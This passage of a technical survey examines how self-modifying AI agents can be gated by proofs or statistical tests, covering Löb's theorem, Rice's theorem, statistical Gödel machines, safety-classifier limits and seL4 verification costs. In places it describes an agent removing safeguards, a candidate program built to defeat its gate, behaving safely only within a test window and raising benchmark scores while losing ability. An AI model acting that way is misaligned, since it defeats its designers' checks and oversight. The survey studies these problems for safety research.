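Anyone can check ψ(n) for a particular n by decoding the number. If ZFC is consistent, each theory therefore proves its own ψ(n) and so trusts the next theory in the chain. The chain is also consistent if ZFC is. If ZFC contained a contradiction, with code n, ψ(n) would be false and the extra axioms of Tₙ would hold trivially. Tₙ would then be sound, and so would Tₙ₋₁, which trusts it, and each earlier theory back to T₀. A contradiction in T₀ would therefore give a proof in ZFC that ZFC is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out unless ZFC is inconsistent.

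But this argument shows only that the theories are consistent, and a consistent theory can still prove false statements. It supposes that ZFC is inconsistent, which hardly anyone believes, so it gives little reason to act on what the theories prove.

### Trust with a countdown

The draft's other main construction, parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same theory. In one formulation, the language gets a symbol κ for a whole number whose value nobody specifies. T consists of ordinary arithmetic plus, for each sentence φ(κ), the axiom

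κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1)).

In words, if T proves something about κ and κ is not zero, then the same thing is true of κ − 1.

Suppose that the cart acts only on a proof that it will stay out of the drop for the next κ steps. It wants to hand over to a successor, with the same rule, after one more step. It can reason as follows:

1. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove.
2. If κ > 0, the successor will act only on a T-proof that the cart stays out of the drop for κ steps after the handover.
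3. By the new axiom, the cart really will stay out of the drop for κ − 1 steps after the handover.
4. The step before the handover is safe too, which the cart can check directly, so the total is κ steps.

The cart can approve the successor, which can approve the next one in the same way. Nobody's axioms get weaker.

If ordinary arithmetic is sound, T is also sound for every value of κ. When κ = 0, the new axioms are true because their condition fails. If all the axioms are true for κ = n, then everything T proves is also true for κ = n, which is what the new axioms require for κ = n + 1. The designers can conclude by induction that the cart stays out of the drop for any number of steps. This amounts to full safety, because any violation of a safety property shows up after finitely many steps.

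T can never prove κ > 0. If it could, it would prove that its own proofs of all sentences that don't mention κ are sound, and by Löb's theorem it would be inconsistent. So when a successor reports a proof of an ordinary fact, such as that a bridge will hold, the agent can conclude only that the fact is true *if* κ > 0. The method also requires goals that can be phrased as a countdown. "Stay out of cell 10 for κ steps" works, but the liveness property "eventually reach cell 9" doesn't. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regarded the underlying puzzles as only partly solved.

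### Replacing truth with assertibility

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes cases in which an agent cannot use information it plainly ought to be able to use. In one, a machine builds an assistant that proves theorems in the machine's own system. The assistant reports that it has proved A₀, the condition under which the machine may act. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly in that system, yet it can conclude only that A₀ is provable, not that it is true. To act, it has to check the proof line by line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

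The designers could let the machine treat "A₀ is provable" as permission to act, just like A₀ itself. That solves this case but not others. For example, the machine might prove that A₀ is either true or provable, without being able to tell which. Either should permit the action, but the machine has proved neither.

Weaver adds a predicate to the language, Assert(A), which means "there is a perfect rational justification for A". A rule called capture allows the step from A to Assert(A), but the logic has no rule for the reverse step. It also drops the law of excluded middle (that every sentence is either true or false) for sentences that involve assertibility. Including either the reverse rule or excluded middle for these sentences would let a version of the liar paradox cause trouble.

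The resulting system proves a single statement about all of its own theorems:

for every sentence A, if the system proves A, then Assert(A).

The proof shows that each axiom is assertible and that the inference rule preserves assertibility, so every line of any proof in the system is assertible. This doesn't violate Löb's theorem, because the conclusion is Assert(A) rather than A.

If the agent knows that its successor will prove an action safe, it can therefore conclude only that it is assertible that the action is safe, not that the action is safe. The designers would have to accept this as sufficient, and Weaver gives them a reason to. If the original arithmetic is sound, the system never proves a false sentence of arithmetic, and it never proves that one is assertible, or that it is assertible that one is assertible, and so on for any number of layers. The layers matter because if a successor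 may act on a proof of Assert(A), its predecessor can conclude only Assert(Assert(A)). The designers still have to assume, from outside the system, that the arithmetic is sound.

### An attempt in a real proof assistant

Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented these ideas in software in 2015. They used HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic, which allows statements about all functions and all sets as well as about individual objects. They implemented the principle "if φ is provable, then φ" by assuming that a large cardinal exists, which is an infinite set so big that the usual axioms cannot prove it exists. With this assumption, they could build a model of the logic inside the logic itself and show that everything provable is true in that model. The theory used to justify the proofs is then stronger than the theory the proofs are written in, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

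With an infinite hierarchy of such assumptions, they could extend the method to "model polymorphism", a relative of the countdown. Its principle is

Tκ₊₁ ⊢ for all n, □φ(n) → φ(n),

where □ refers to proofs in Tκ and κ marks a level in the hierarchy.

Kumar and Fallenstein then tried to build a complete agent for Botworld, a grid world in which robots can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram other robots. The agent had to change itself into a provably safe agent of the same overall design, where "safe" could mean, for example, that a particular robot is never destroyed. By 2017 they had formalised Botworld, designed the suggester–verifier agent and partly proved it correct.

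The remaining difficulties were mostly engineering. The agent should be able to run whatever suggester program it receives, but verified support for this was still a research topic, so they spliced the suggester's text into the agent's program instead. Each of the suggester's proofs also had to include an internal copy of Botworld, its utility function and the machinery of model polymorphism. Their software's running time grew faster than the number of definitions. Kumar estimated that a self-improving Botworld agent would take another 4 person-years, on top of more than 25 that had gone into the underlying tools. That is a lot of work for a toy world, although he thought the project looked possible.

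### Probability instead of proof

Löb's theorem is about proof, but an agent may trust a successor without being certain that its reasoning is sound. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. The same year, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz showed that an agent can hold consistent beliefs about its own probabilities if it knows them only to within an arbitrarily small error. A computer could not run their system in practice.

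*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, gives an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it calculates. It treats each probability as the price of a bet. A perfectly rational agent would refuse any set of bets that is certain to lose money, but that requires knowing every logical consequence of its beliefs. Logical induction requires only that no easily computed betting strategy can exploit the prices indefinitely. An algorithm that meets this condition comes to trust its own future probabilities without proving that they are right.

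The guarantees apply in the long run. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) point out in *Understanding Trust* that the early beliefs of such an algorithm can be almost anything, because it has not yet done much computation. Early errors may be forgivable in a forecaster, but a single one might lead an agent that can rewrite itself to remove the machinery that would have corrected the error.

Demski and colleagues study whether an agent would *want* to modify its later decisions. They say the agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to change those decisions. Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which chooses the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation.

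An agent that chooses its entire policy in a single calculation has no reason to modify itself, as long as its rewards depend only on its behaviour and not on how it thinks. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because such an agent never has to trust anyone. They turn to UDT 1.0, which decides one situation at a time, and illustrate its weakness with two buttons. The agent chooses red or green, forgets its choice, and then chooses again, knowing this is its second choice. Two greens earn it $10, two reds earn it $5, and a mixed pair earns it nothing. If it is 80% confident that it chose red the first time, red is worth $4 on average and green only $2, so it may settle for the worse pair. An agent with this problem would have good reason to modify itself, so the theorem has to exclude such cases by assumption.

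The theorem considers an action that modifies the agent by fixing what it will do in one later situation. The proof compares this action with the best alternative:

1. The modification is worth exactly as much as an action that looks the same from outside, if the agent then makes the fixed choice anyway. (For example, a robot could pretend to solder its own circuits and later behave as if it had.)
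2. This is worth at most as much as the best possible combination of an action now and a choice later.
3. The agent expects its own later decision to be as good as the later half of that combination.
4. It can therefore do at least as well with some action that does not modify it.

The agent needs to know how it will make its later choice but doesn't need to predict the choice itself, so the result is consistent with the point about Vingean reflection. But step 3 is a strong assumption, because the agent must know, or overestimate, the value of its later choice before working out what to choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They describe their results as mathematical sketches, and the results require that each modification affect only one later situation.

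*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to weaken step 3. If the agent's estimate is off by at most ε, a modification can look better than the best alternative by at most ε, because the other steps do not amplify the error. Under further assumptions about how the agent learns, the average error over time tends to zero. But a low average still allows rare failures. If the error were 1 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and 0 otherwise, the average over a million rounds would be only 0.001, but the agent could have made a bad change in a thousand of them. The paper also needs either an assumption that separates the agent's decisions from one another or a requirement that the agent explore its environment, and a cart that explores freely may go over the drop.

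Even a perfect version of the theorem would show only that the agent has no positive reason to change. If its utility function gives no weight to a safeguard, the agent may rate removing the safeguard exactly as highly as keeping it, and the theorem does not rule out the removal.

### How far the obstacle reaches

The Löbian obstacle blocks one kind of argument, from "the successor will have a proof" to "what it proves is true". Many safety proofs do not use this argument. Suppose the cart's successor has a new suggester, a new verifier and even a false set of axioms, but still passes every step through the line that caps it. The current cart can read the successor's code and prove that the position never exceeds 9. The proof has the same two cases as before, and neither mentions the successor's axioms or proofs. Löb's theorem is irrelevant because the symbol □ does not occur in the proof.

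*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore overstates the Löbian obstacle by treating it as a formal limit on self-improving language models that forbids "full certification of a structural successor". The obstacle does forbid this if full certification means proving that all of the successor's reasoning is sound, but not if it means proving that the successor has some fixed property that the designers care about. The paper itself settles for approximate trust over a limited period.

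An agent can pass on a proof-based gate without trusting it, just as it could install a stricter gate without proving either one sound. It only has to prove that the successor's code contains an exact copy of the gate and no way to bypass it. The designers, who believe that the gate's axioms are sound, can then carry out the induction over generations from outside, but every generation keeps the original logic.

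Recent systems that combine language models with proofs take this approach. In *L3M* (2026), an agent extends itself with sealed programs, which Lean checks before the system admits them. The agent in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) may rewrite its own code for finding proofs, but a fixed program outside its control rechecks every result. This program ignores the agent's claims of success and rejects "sorry", a keyword that lets Lean accept an unfinished proof. It also rejects commands that could replace the assigned theorem with an easier one. Neither system's checker has to approve its own replacement.

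A fixed property is enough only when the designers can state it in terms of the code. The cap works because the designers know the cart's one dangerous move in advance. An agent that designs medicines or manages a power grid will meet dangers that nobody listed, and its safety may then depend on its judgement. To approve a successor for such work, the agent would need grounds to trust the successor's reasoning.

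### Does it matter for real systems?

Researchers who take the obstacle seriously usually have in mind an agent that goes through very many changes, including changes to how it reasons. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes how such an agent could collapse into "inconsistency or conservatism", either accepting a theory that proves everything or rejecting successors it ought to approve. Steunebrink's worry about Löb's theorem concerned an agent of this kind, the Gödel machine.

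Demski and colleagues give a different reason. They want an AI system that is "not motivated to modify or remove safeguards", and a system has reason to get around a gate it regards as a mistake. They also ask when humans can justifiably trust an AI system's decisions and whether the system will let humans correct it. They concede that tiling theorems have a long way to go before they can give significant practical advice on any of this.

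Other problems probably come first. Kumar and Fallenstein, who spent years on the obstacle, called proofs about AI premature in 2017 because nobody had clear specifications for what to prove. The best-known self-modifying agents, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, accept changes based on tests, so they don't need to trust a successor's proofs. Designers can also avoid the obstacle as long as they can keep a small gate fixed and out of the agent's reach.

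How much this problem matters therefore depends mainly on whether a fixed gate will remain acceptable. The gate's logic may turn out to be too weak for the successors people want to build, and someone will then have to decide whether to trust stronger axioms. Mathematicians already rely on experience and judgement when they adopt a new axiom, since the old axioms cannot prove that the new one is sound.

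## What can a gate guarantee when no proof can be found?

A proof-based gate rejects every change that arrives without a proof of safety. Such a change may be unsafe, or it may be safe but unproven, either because nobody has found a proof or because none exists. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, shows that for programs in general, no gate can accept every safe change and reject every unsafe one.

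### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem concerns what programs do, not how their code is written. For any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, Rice proved that no procedure can take an arbitrary program, always finish, and always correctly determine whether the program has that property.

A version of the proof for the cart is short. Suppose a gate could tell, for every possible cart program, whether it ever drives the cart into cell 10. Pick any other program M, which need have nothing to do with carts, and write a cart program that works as follows:

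1. At each step, run one more instruction of M and keep the cart still.
2. If M finishes, drive right until the cart reaches cell 10.

This cart enters the drop exactly when M finishes, so the gate's verdict would reveal whether M ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can work this out for every program, so the gate cannot exist. The proof for other properties is similar.

By Rice's theorem, therefore, no gate for arbitrary programs can always halt and be both sound and complete. Dropping any one of these requirements makes the others easy to meet, as we have already seen for soundness and completeness. A gate that may run forever can search for a violation and reject the program if it finds one. It never gives a wrong answer, but it runs forever on safe programs.

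The theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe, as we did for the cart. It also doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, so a gate can easily check that a new cart program still contains the line with the cap.

### A candidate that consults the gate

*The Self-Improvement Problem* constructs a specific program on which any given gate fails. The gate's task there is to accept a new program if and only if it is better than the current one. A program scores 1 if it halts on the input 0 and outputs 1, and otherwise it scores 0. The current program scores 0. The candidate contains a copy of the gate and of its own text, and it does the following:

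1. It runs the gate on itself.
2. If the gate accepts, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects, it outputs 1.

If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate scores 0 and is no improvement, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects the candidate, the candidate scores 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement and is not complete. The same argument applies to safety, using a cart program that drives into the drop if the gate accepts it and stands still if the gate rejects it.

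Such a candidate is more plausible for a self-improving agent than for ordinary software, because the part of the agent that proposes changes receives the gate's accept-or-reject results and could learn to predict them.

The paper covers several possible ways around the problem. Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help. If a random gate always halts and is wrong with probability at most 1/3, another program can compute its exact chance of accepting each candidate. That program could then serve as a gate that always decides correctly, which is impossible. Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists. Having the gate pick just one improvement from a list of proposals doesn't help either, because the list can contain a proposal that depends on the gate's choice. The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a human.

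The paper lists no journal or conference, but its main theorems are formalized in Lean. The result about gates is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, as acknowledged in the paper.

### Checking within a time limit

The problem becomes decidable if the gate considers a fixed number of candidates and scores each only on what it does within a fixed number of steps T. The gate can then run every candidate for T steps and pick one that scores better than the current program. The self-referring candidate no longer works, because it would have to run the whole gate within T steps. The gate takes longer than that, since it simulates candidates for up to T steps each.

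For an agent that interacts with an environment, the gate also needs a finite set of percepts and a model of how likely each one is. It may have to examine every sequence of percepts up to the time limit. The cart has about 10³⁰ possible sequences over 100 steps, so a decidable check can still be far too slow to use.

The guarantee also covers only the first T steps. A cart program that waits for T steps and then drives into the drop would pass. *The Self-Improvement Problem* shows that a harmful trend can develop even without such deception. Suppose an agent can solve all ten tasks on a benchmark, but too slowly for the time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes the agent fast enough at one task but unable to solve another. After five updates, the benchmark score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the agent can solve at all has fallen from 10 to 5. The gate's verdict on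 the benchmark score was correct every time. The paper recommends occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss.

### Does this rule out a verified general agent?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) draws a much broader conclusion from these results in the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, arguing that a system's safety can be permanently certified only if its behaviour has stopped changing, in which case it is no longer general.

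The main theorem concerns a fixed rule Φ that turns each program into its successor. If Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether Φ will preserve its safety. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property that Φ preserves a program's safety.

One condition of the theorem is that programs with the same behaviour have successors with the same behaviour. A proof-based gate does not necessarily meet this condition, because it checks a program's text and may accept one version while rejecting an equivalent one that came without a proof. A sound gate also never lets a safe program turn into an unsafe one, so the theorem does not apply to an agent behind such a gate.

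The broader conclusion doesn't follow in any case, because it may still be possible to certify a particular changing program even though no algorithm works for all of them. When the cap sits in a fixed interpreter, a single proof covers every version of the cart's program, even if the cart keeps rewriting it and changing its behaviour forever.

Another theorem in the preprint states that an evolving system can pass any verifier that checks its behaviour on only finitely many inputs, by behaving well on those inputs and badly on others. This is a real limit of testing, but the theorem doesn't apply to a verifier that analyses the code itself.

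Gumbau Mezquita also considers the objection that real computers have finite memory, so every state could in principle be checked. He accepts this for a single fixed machine but notes that the check may be hopelessly slow. A claim about all possible finite machines is again undecidable, by a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. This matters if an agent may move to hardware its designers did not foresee.

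### What a sound gate gives up

Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, which a gate doesn't have to handle. It can require a proof with every submission, and whoever writes the new program can choose a design that is easy to prove safe. However, a gate that requires proofs rejects some good changes.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* shows that a gate with a fixed proof system misses infinitely many improvements. A computer could list everything the gate would ever accept by trying all possible proofs in turn, but no computer can list exactly the true improvements. If the gate missed only finitely many, someone could add them to the computer's list by hand, and a computer could then list exactly the true improvements after all. The same argument applies to safe programs.

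When the gate rejects a safe program, it may still accept an equivalent one. Let Q be any safe cart program, and pass its steps through the cap. Since Q never tries to enter cell 10, the cap never changes what it does. The capped program therefore behaves exactly like Q, and the proof that it is safe takes one line. So the cart doesn't have to give up any safe behaviour, even though the gate rejects many safe programs.

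A run-time check can guarantee safety whenever a simple component can recognise a dangerous action in time and has a safe one to replace it with, as a shield does. It can't guarantee that a new program is better than the last one, because no run-time check can turn a poor program into an improvement. Undecidability is therefore a greater obstacle to proving improvement than to proving safety. It can still be an obstacle to safety when the danger is hard to recognise, for example if a robot has to judge whether a bystander will step into its path.

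How much a conservative gate limits an agent in practice depends on its design. Gordon's fast test rejected many safe edits, whereas Banerjee and colleagues' agents succeeded more often with a proof requirement than without one.

### An error budget for many changes

Where no proof is available, the gate can test the change instead and accept a small risk of error. The risk adds up over many changes, as it does over many steps. If a gate has a 1% chance of a bad acceptance at each of 100 independent changes, the chance of at least one is

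1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The designers can avoid this by fixing a total error budget and giving each change a share of it. With a budget of 5% and at most 100 changes, each test may err with probability 0.05%. The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual chances, here 5%, whether or not the errors are independent.

If the number of changes has no limit, the shares have to shrink. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, suggest giving the kth test the share

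αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)],

where δ is the total budget. These shares never add up to more than δ. With δ = 5%, the first test may err with probability 2.5%, the tenth with probability 0.045%, and the hundredth with probability of about one in 200,000.

Stricter tests need more data. Suppose a new version solves 2 percentage points more tasks than the current one, and the designers want a 90% chance of detecting this. Wu and colleagues' formula for a simple test gives about 59,000 paired comparisons at the first attempt, 126,000 at the hundredth and 249,000 at the millionth. The size of the improvement matters much more, since detecting an improvement of 0.2 points requires 100 times as many comparisons.

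### Statistical Gödel Machines

Wu and colleagues replace the Gödel machine's proof of improvement with a statistical test. Their method, first released as a preprint in 2025 and later revised, works as follows:

1. The agent proposes a change and may try it out on development data.
2. The gate freezes the candidate, the current version, the scoring rule and the share of the error budget, all before it sees any test data.
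3. It compares the two versions on newly drawn examples.
4. If the evidence is strong enough, it installs the candidate. Otherwise it keeps the current version.
5. It records that the share is spent, even if the attempt failed.

If each test is valid given everything that happened before it, the probability of *ever* accepting a change that brings no improvement is at most δ. The guarantee also requires that the agent cannot alter the test, its data or the record of the budget.

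An ordinary test becomes unreliable if the gate keeps checking the results and stops as soon as they look good. Wu and colleagues describe an "anytime-valid" alternative, which works like a series of bets. The gate starts with an imaginary dollar and stakes, say, half its money on the candidate in each comparison. A win multiplies the money by 1.5, a loss multiplies it by 0.5, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the bets are not favourable, and the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α dollars is at most α. The gate can therefore check the total after every comparison and accept the candidate once it reaches 1/α. At the first attempt, with α = 2.5%, the gate needs 40 dollars, which takes ten wins without a loss.

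In one experiment, the system adjusted the settings of a numerical integration program to solve as many of 36 problems as possible to a given accuracy. The table shows averages over 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each, except in the errors column.

| Rule for accepting a change | Runs with at least one non-improving change | Final share of problems solved | Comparisons used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
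| A separate 5% test for each change | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Total error budget of 5% | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Confirming each change clearly helped, but sharing out a total budget gave no advantage over separate tests. In four simulated settings with noisier results, the budget reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from between 3.35% and 3.95% to between 0.15% and 0.20%. But almost all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that made no difference, not harmful ones. The system also used more data and ended with a lower score in all four settings. With each attempt limited to 512 comparisons, the chance of accepting one kind of modest improvement fell from 29% with a 5% test to under 5% at the tenth attempt under the budget.

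Wu and colleagues also tried the method on an image classifier. The gate accepted the first change, which raised accuracy on 25,000 test draws by 11.9 percentage points. It rejected the second, which had gained 0.4 points on the development data but nothing on the fresh test. Two attempts are enough to show that the procedure runs, but too few to show that its error rate is right over a long series of changes.

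Sengupta's SEA (2026) builds on this work. According to Wu and colleagues, it combines anytime-valid tests and a fixed error budget with a broader agent architecture. SEA does not prove that this combination remains safe when the agent's own changes alter the data it meets. This is a serious gap for a self-modifying agent, because a coding agent that improves may be given harder tasks than those the gate tested it on.

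The certificates are about average scores, and an agent could improve its average while becoming more likely to cause a rare disaster. To show by direct testing, at the first attempt's error level, that a new version violates a safety property in fewer than one in a million runs, the gate would need about 3.7 million test runs without a violation. At the hundredth attempt, it would need about 12 million. Even then, the tests would not show that violations never happen, as a proof can.

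### Repeated checks and limits on capacity

Running an unreliable checker several times is another way to reduce errors. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) considers a checker that gives the wrong verdict on any given submission with probability at most 1/3. If the gate takes the majority of N independent checks, the probability of error is at most e^(−N/18), so 249 checks bring it below one in a million. Repetition doesn't widen the range of submissions that the gate accepts. The bound also requires independent checks, and 249 queries to the same language model may all fail in the same way. If a misleading comment in the code causes the model to give the wrong verdict on most queries, the majority will be wrong too.

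*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies a different risk, that an agent makes itself too flexible to learn reliably from the data it has. Suppose the agent uses a polynomial to separate two classes of points on a line. Raising the polynomial's degree never worsens the best fit to the training data, so an agent that judges itself by this fit may keep raising it. With a high enough degree, the polynomial can fit any labels, even random ones, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the agent will classify new points correctly.

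A standard measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent keeps a guarantee of learning from enough data, whatever the data's source, if and only if the set of all rules it could reach through its own changes has a finite VC dimension. The guarantee covers the worst possible source, so an agent without this limit won't necessarily fail on ordinary data.

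Their gate accepts a change only if the new version has a clearly lower error on separate validation data and all the rules it could learn belong to a collection that the designers fixed in advance. The validation data are then reliable for the whole collection at once, so the gate can use the same data to test any number of changes without dividing up an error budget. With high probability, every accepted change lowers the true error by at least a chosen margin τ. If the error starts at 30%, the best rule in the collection has an error of 10%, and τ is 1 percentage point, the agent can make at most 20 changes.

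This requires the designers to limit in advance what the agent can become. The proof also assumes that all data come independently from one unchanging source, and it covers prediction errors, not safety properties. Wang and colleagues stress that the gate must be protected, since an agent might otherwise gain by weakening the limit. Their paper carries a notice that it was reviewed on OpenReview, a peer-review platform. Lu's paper lists no journal or conference.

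### 87 changes or 500,000?

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that gates which classify changes as safe or unsafe face a limit that gates based on proof escape. The paper, a preprint, considers changes to an agent's learned parameters. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the nth change if it is unsafe, and tₙ the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens requires that

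δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite, and
t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + … is infinite.

The first condition limits the total risk. The second means that the agent can go on changing indefinitely.

A classifier looks at some features of the new parameters and accepts the change if they look safe. Scrivens assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap, so that no set of feature values occurs only among the safe ones. Then

tₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β,

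where C and β depend on the overlap and β is between 0 and 1. In other words, a gate that accepts very few unsafe changes can't accept many safe ones. If the features of the two groups follow bell curves one standard deviation apart, the inequality holds with β = 2/3 and C ≈ 2.72. Suppose the designers tighten the gate so that δₙ = 1/n². Then tₙ is at most 2.72/n^(4/3), and these values add up to less than 10 however long the agent runs. The second condition fails.

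This argument works when δₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1. Scrivens concedes that a classifier may meet both conditions if δₙ shrinks more slowly, for example like 1/(n ln² n).

Scrivens calculates the best any classifier could do over a limited number of changes. In one example, there are a million proposed changes, the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves one standard deviation apart, and the total risk budget is 1, which allows δₙ to be one in a million for each change. The best classifier then accepts a safe change with probability 0.000087, so it would accept about 87 changes if every proposal were safe. Scrivens compares this with 500,000 for a verifier. These totals count safe changes, whether or not they improve the agent.

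A budget of 1 is generous, because if all the proposals were unsafe, the chance of accepting at least one would be 63%. With a budget of 0.05, the classifier's ceiling falls to about 8. But the ceiling depends heavily on how well the features separate the two groups. With bell curves five standard deviations apart, it would be almost 600,000, higher than the verifier's total. Scrivens reports separations below 0.1 in three control systems, which would lower the ceiling even further. If the overlap comes from noisy measurements, however, the gate can reduce it by testing each change more times. Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues show that a gate with a finite error budget will accept only finitely many changes if there is a fixed limit on how strong the evidence for each change can be.

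The verifier's 500,000 is simply half of a million, and Scrivens doesn't derive the rate of one half for a real agent. The verifier starts from parameters θ₀ that are known to be safe with a margin m, such as a robot's smallest distance to any obstacle. It also needs a Lipschitz constant L, a number such that changing the parameters by a distance x alters the robot's path by at most Lx. Any parameters within the radius

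r = m / L

of θ₀ are then safe, and the verifier accepts exactly those. This part is a valid proof if L is correct.

How often a proposal falls inside this ball depends on the size of the proposed changes. If each of d parameters changes randomly by a typical amount σ, about half of the proposals fall inside when σ = r/√d. The rate soon drops towards zero as σ increases and approaches 1 as σ decreases, so the figure of one half results from the choice of σ. It also requires every proposal to start from θ₀. The half-million accepted versions would all lie in the same small ball around the original, whereas an agent that built each change on the last would soon leave it. Using formulas for L, Scrivens calculates that the ball has room for between 2.3 and 11.6 training steps, depending on the model. The lowest figure is for a model the size of Qwen-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters.

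The contrast between classifying and verifying is also less fundamental than the paper suggests. A classifier whose only feature was the distance from θ₀ could accept exactly the changes inside the ball and never accept an unsafe one. The impossibility theorem wouldn't apply to it, because no unsafe change has a distance below r. The verifier's advantage comes from having a proof that a region contains no unsafe changes.

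Scrivens tested the method on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, of which 147,456 add-on parameters could change. A version counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice the starting value of 16.3. All 50 versions tested inside the ball were safe, and 8 of 100 outside it were not. Several things limit what follows from this:

- Scrivens estimated L from sample measurements and multiplied it by 5 for safety. This doesn't prove that L is large enough, and the paper calls the guarantee conditional for that reason.
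- The margin and the estimated L give a radius of about 97, but the test used 2.53, because Scrivens capped the radius at half the size of the original parameter vector. Most of the region that the formula declares safe went untested.
- Fifty successes out of 50 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%.
- A model can predict text well and still give dangerous advice.

A companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), lets an agent travel further by moving the ball. When the agent nears the edge, the gate can check the new parameters and, if they are safe, draw a new ball around them. In a simulated robot arm, ten such balls allowed a clear improvement in reward, and the gate accepted no unsafe changes. A language model with 7.6 billion parameters moved 234 times the radius of a single ball in 200 training steps.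 No violation was detected there either, but this result also relies on estimated values of L.

Moving the ball makes the scheme much more useful. It resembles the induction over generations, in that the safety of each centre supports the safety of the next. But each new centre needs its own check, and for the language model that check was a test on sample prompts. A stricter version with 50 prompts found 20 violations that a simpler one had missed. If an unsafe centre passes the check, the ball around it offers no protection, even if L is exactly right.

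## How does the cost of proof grow with the size of the software?

A proof-based gate can accept changes only as fast as people or machines can prove them safe. Most evidence about the effort such proofs require comes from conventional software, and the best-documented case is seL4, a verified operating-system kernel.

### What hand-written proofs have cost

seL4 is a microkernel, which contains only the parts of an operating system that need unrestricted access to the hardware. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, according to Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, counts 7,500 lines of the C code as verified, because the proof leaves out the code that starts the kernel.

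The team proved a property called functional correctness. They wrote an abstract specification of 4,900 lines that describes what every call to the kernel does, and proved that the C code does only what the specification allows. The kernel therefore never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, whatever programs run on it. The 2009 proof assumed that the C compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues report later proofs that the kernel's machine code correctly implements the C code and that the kernel enforces its access controls.

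The 2009 proof is 200,000 lines long in the proof assistant Isabelle, including libraries and some software-generated lines. It took about 20 person-years, nine for tools and libraries that other projects could reuse and 11 for seL4 itself. Designing and programming the kernel took 2.2 person-years, so the proof took five times as much work as the program, even without the tools. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take 6 person-years. They also cite a rule of thumb of $10,000 per line of code for a demanding security certification, which would come to $87 million for seL4 and give less assurance than the proof.

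*Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) reports that CompCert, the verified C compiler, had taken 4 person-years and 50,000 lines of Coq. Leroy used Coq both to program the compiler and to prove it correct, so those lines are not all proof. Leroy points out in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that any safety property proved about the source code also holds for the code CompCert produces.

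People often compare verification projects by lines of proof per line of code. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post by microkerneldude on the blog of seL4 co-author Gernot Heiser, calls this ratio meaningless and gives fuller figures. The table shows some of them, in thousands of lines. In an interactive proof, people guide the prover through the argument, while an automated prover searches for most of the steps itself.

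| System | Code | Specification | Hand-written proof | Type of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | interactive |
| CertiKOS | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | interactive |
| SeKVM | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | interactive |
| Ironclad | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | automated |

Heiser objects that the effort of a proof depends on how much the specification requires. It is fairly easy to prove that a sorting function returns its numbers in increasing order, but it takes much more work to prove that it also returns the same numbers it was given, each as often as before, even though the code hasn't changed. Heiser has an interest in making this argument, since the usual ratio makes seL4 look inefficient, but the sorting example is hard to dispute.

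### Why proofs outgrow programs

In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (2015), Matichuk, Murray and colleagues looked for a measure that predicts the size of a proof before anyone writes it. They analysed 15,018 lemmas (intermediate theorems) from seL4 and two other large projects, about 215,000 lines of proof in all. They measured the size of a lemma's statement by counting the distinct definitions needed to write it, including the definitions that those definitions use. They measured the size of its proof by counting the lines needed to prove it, including the proofs of the lemmas it depends on.

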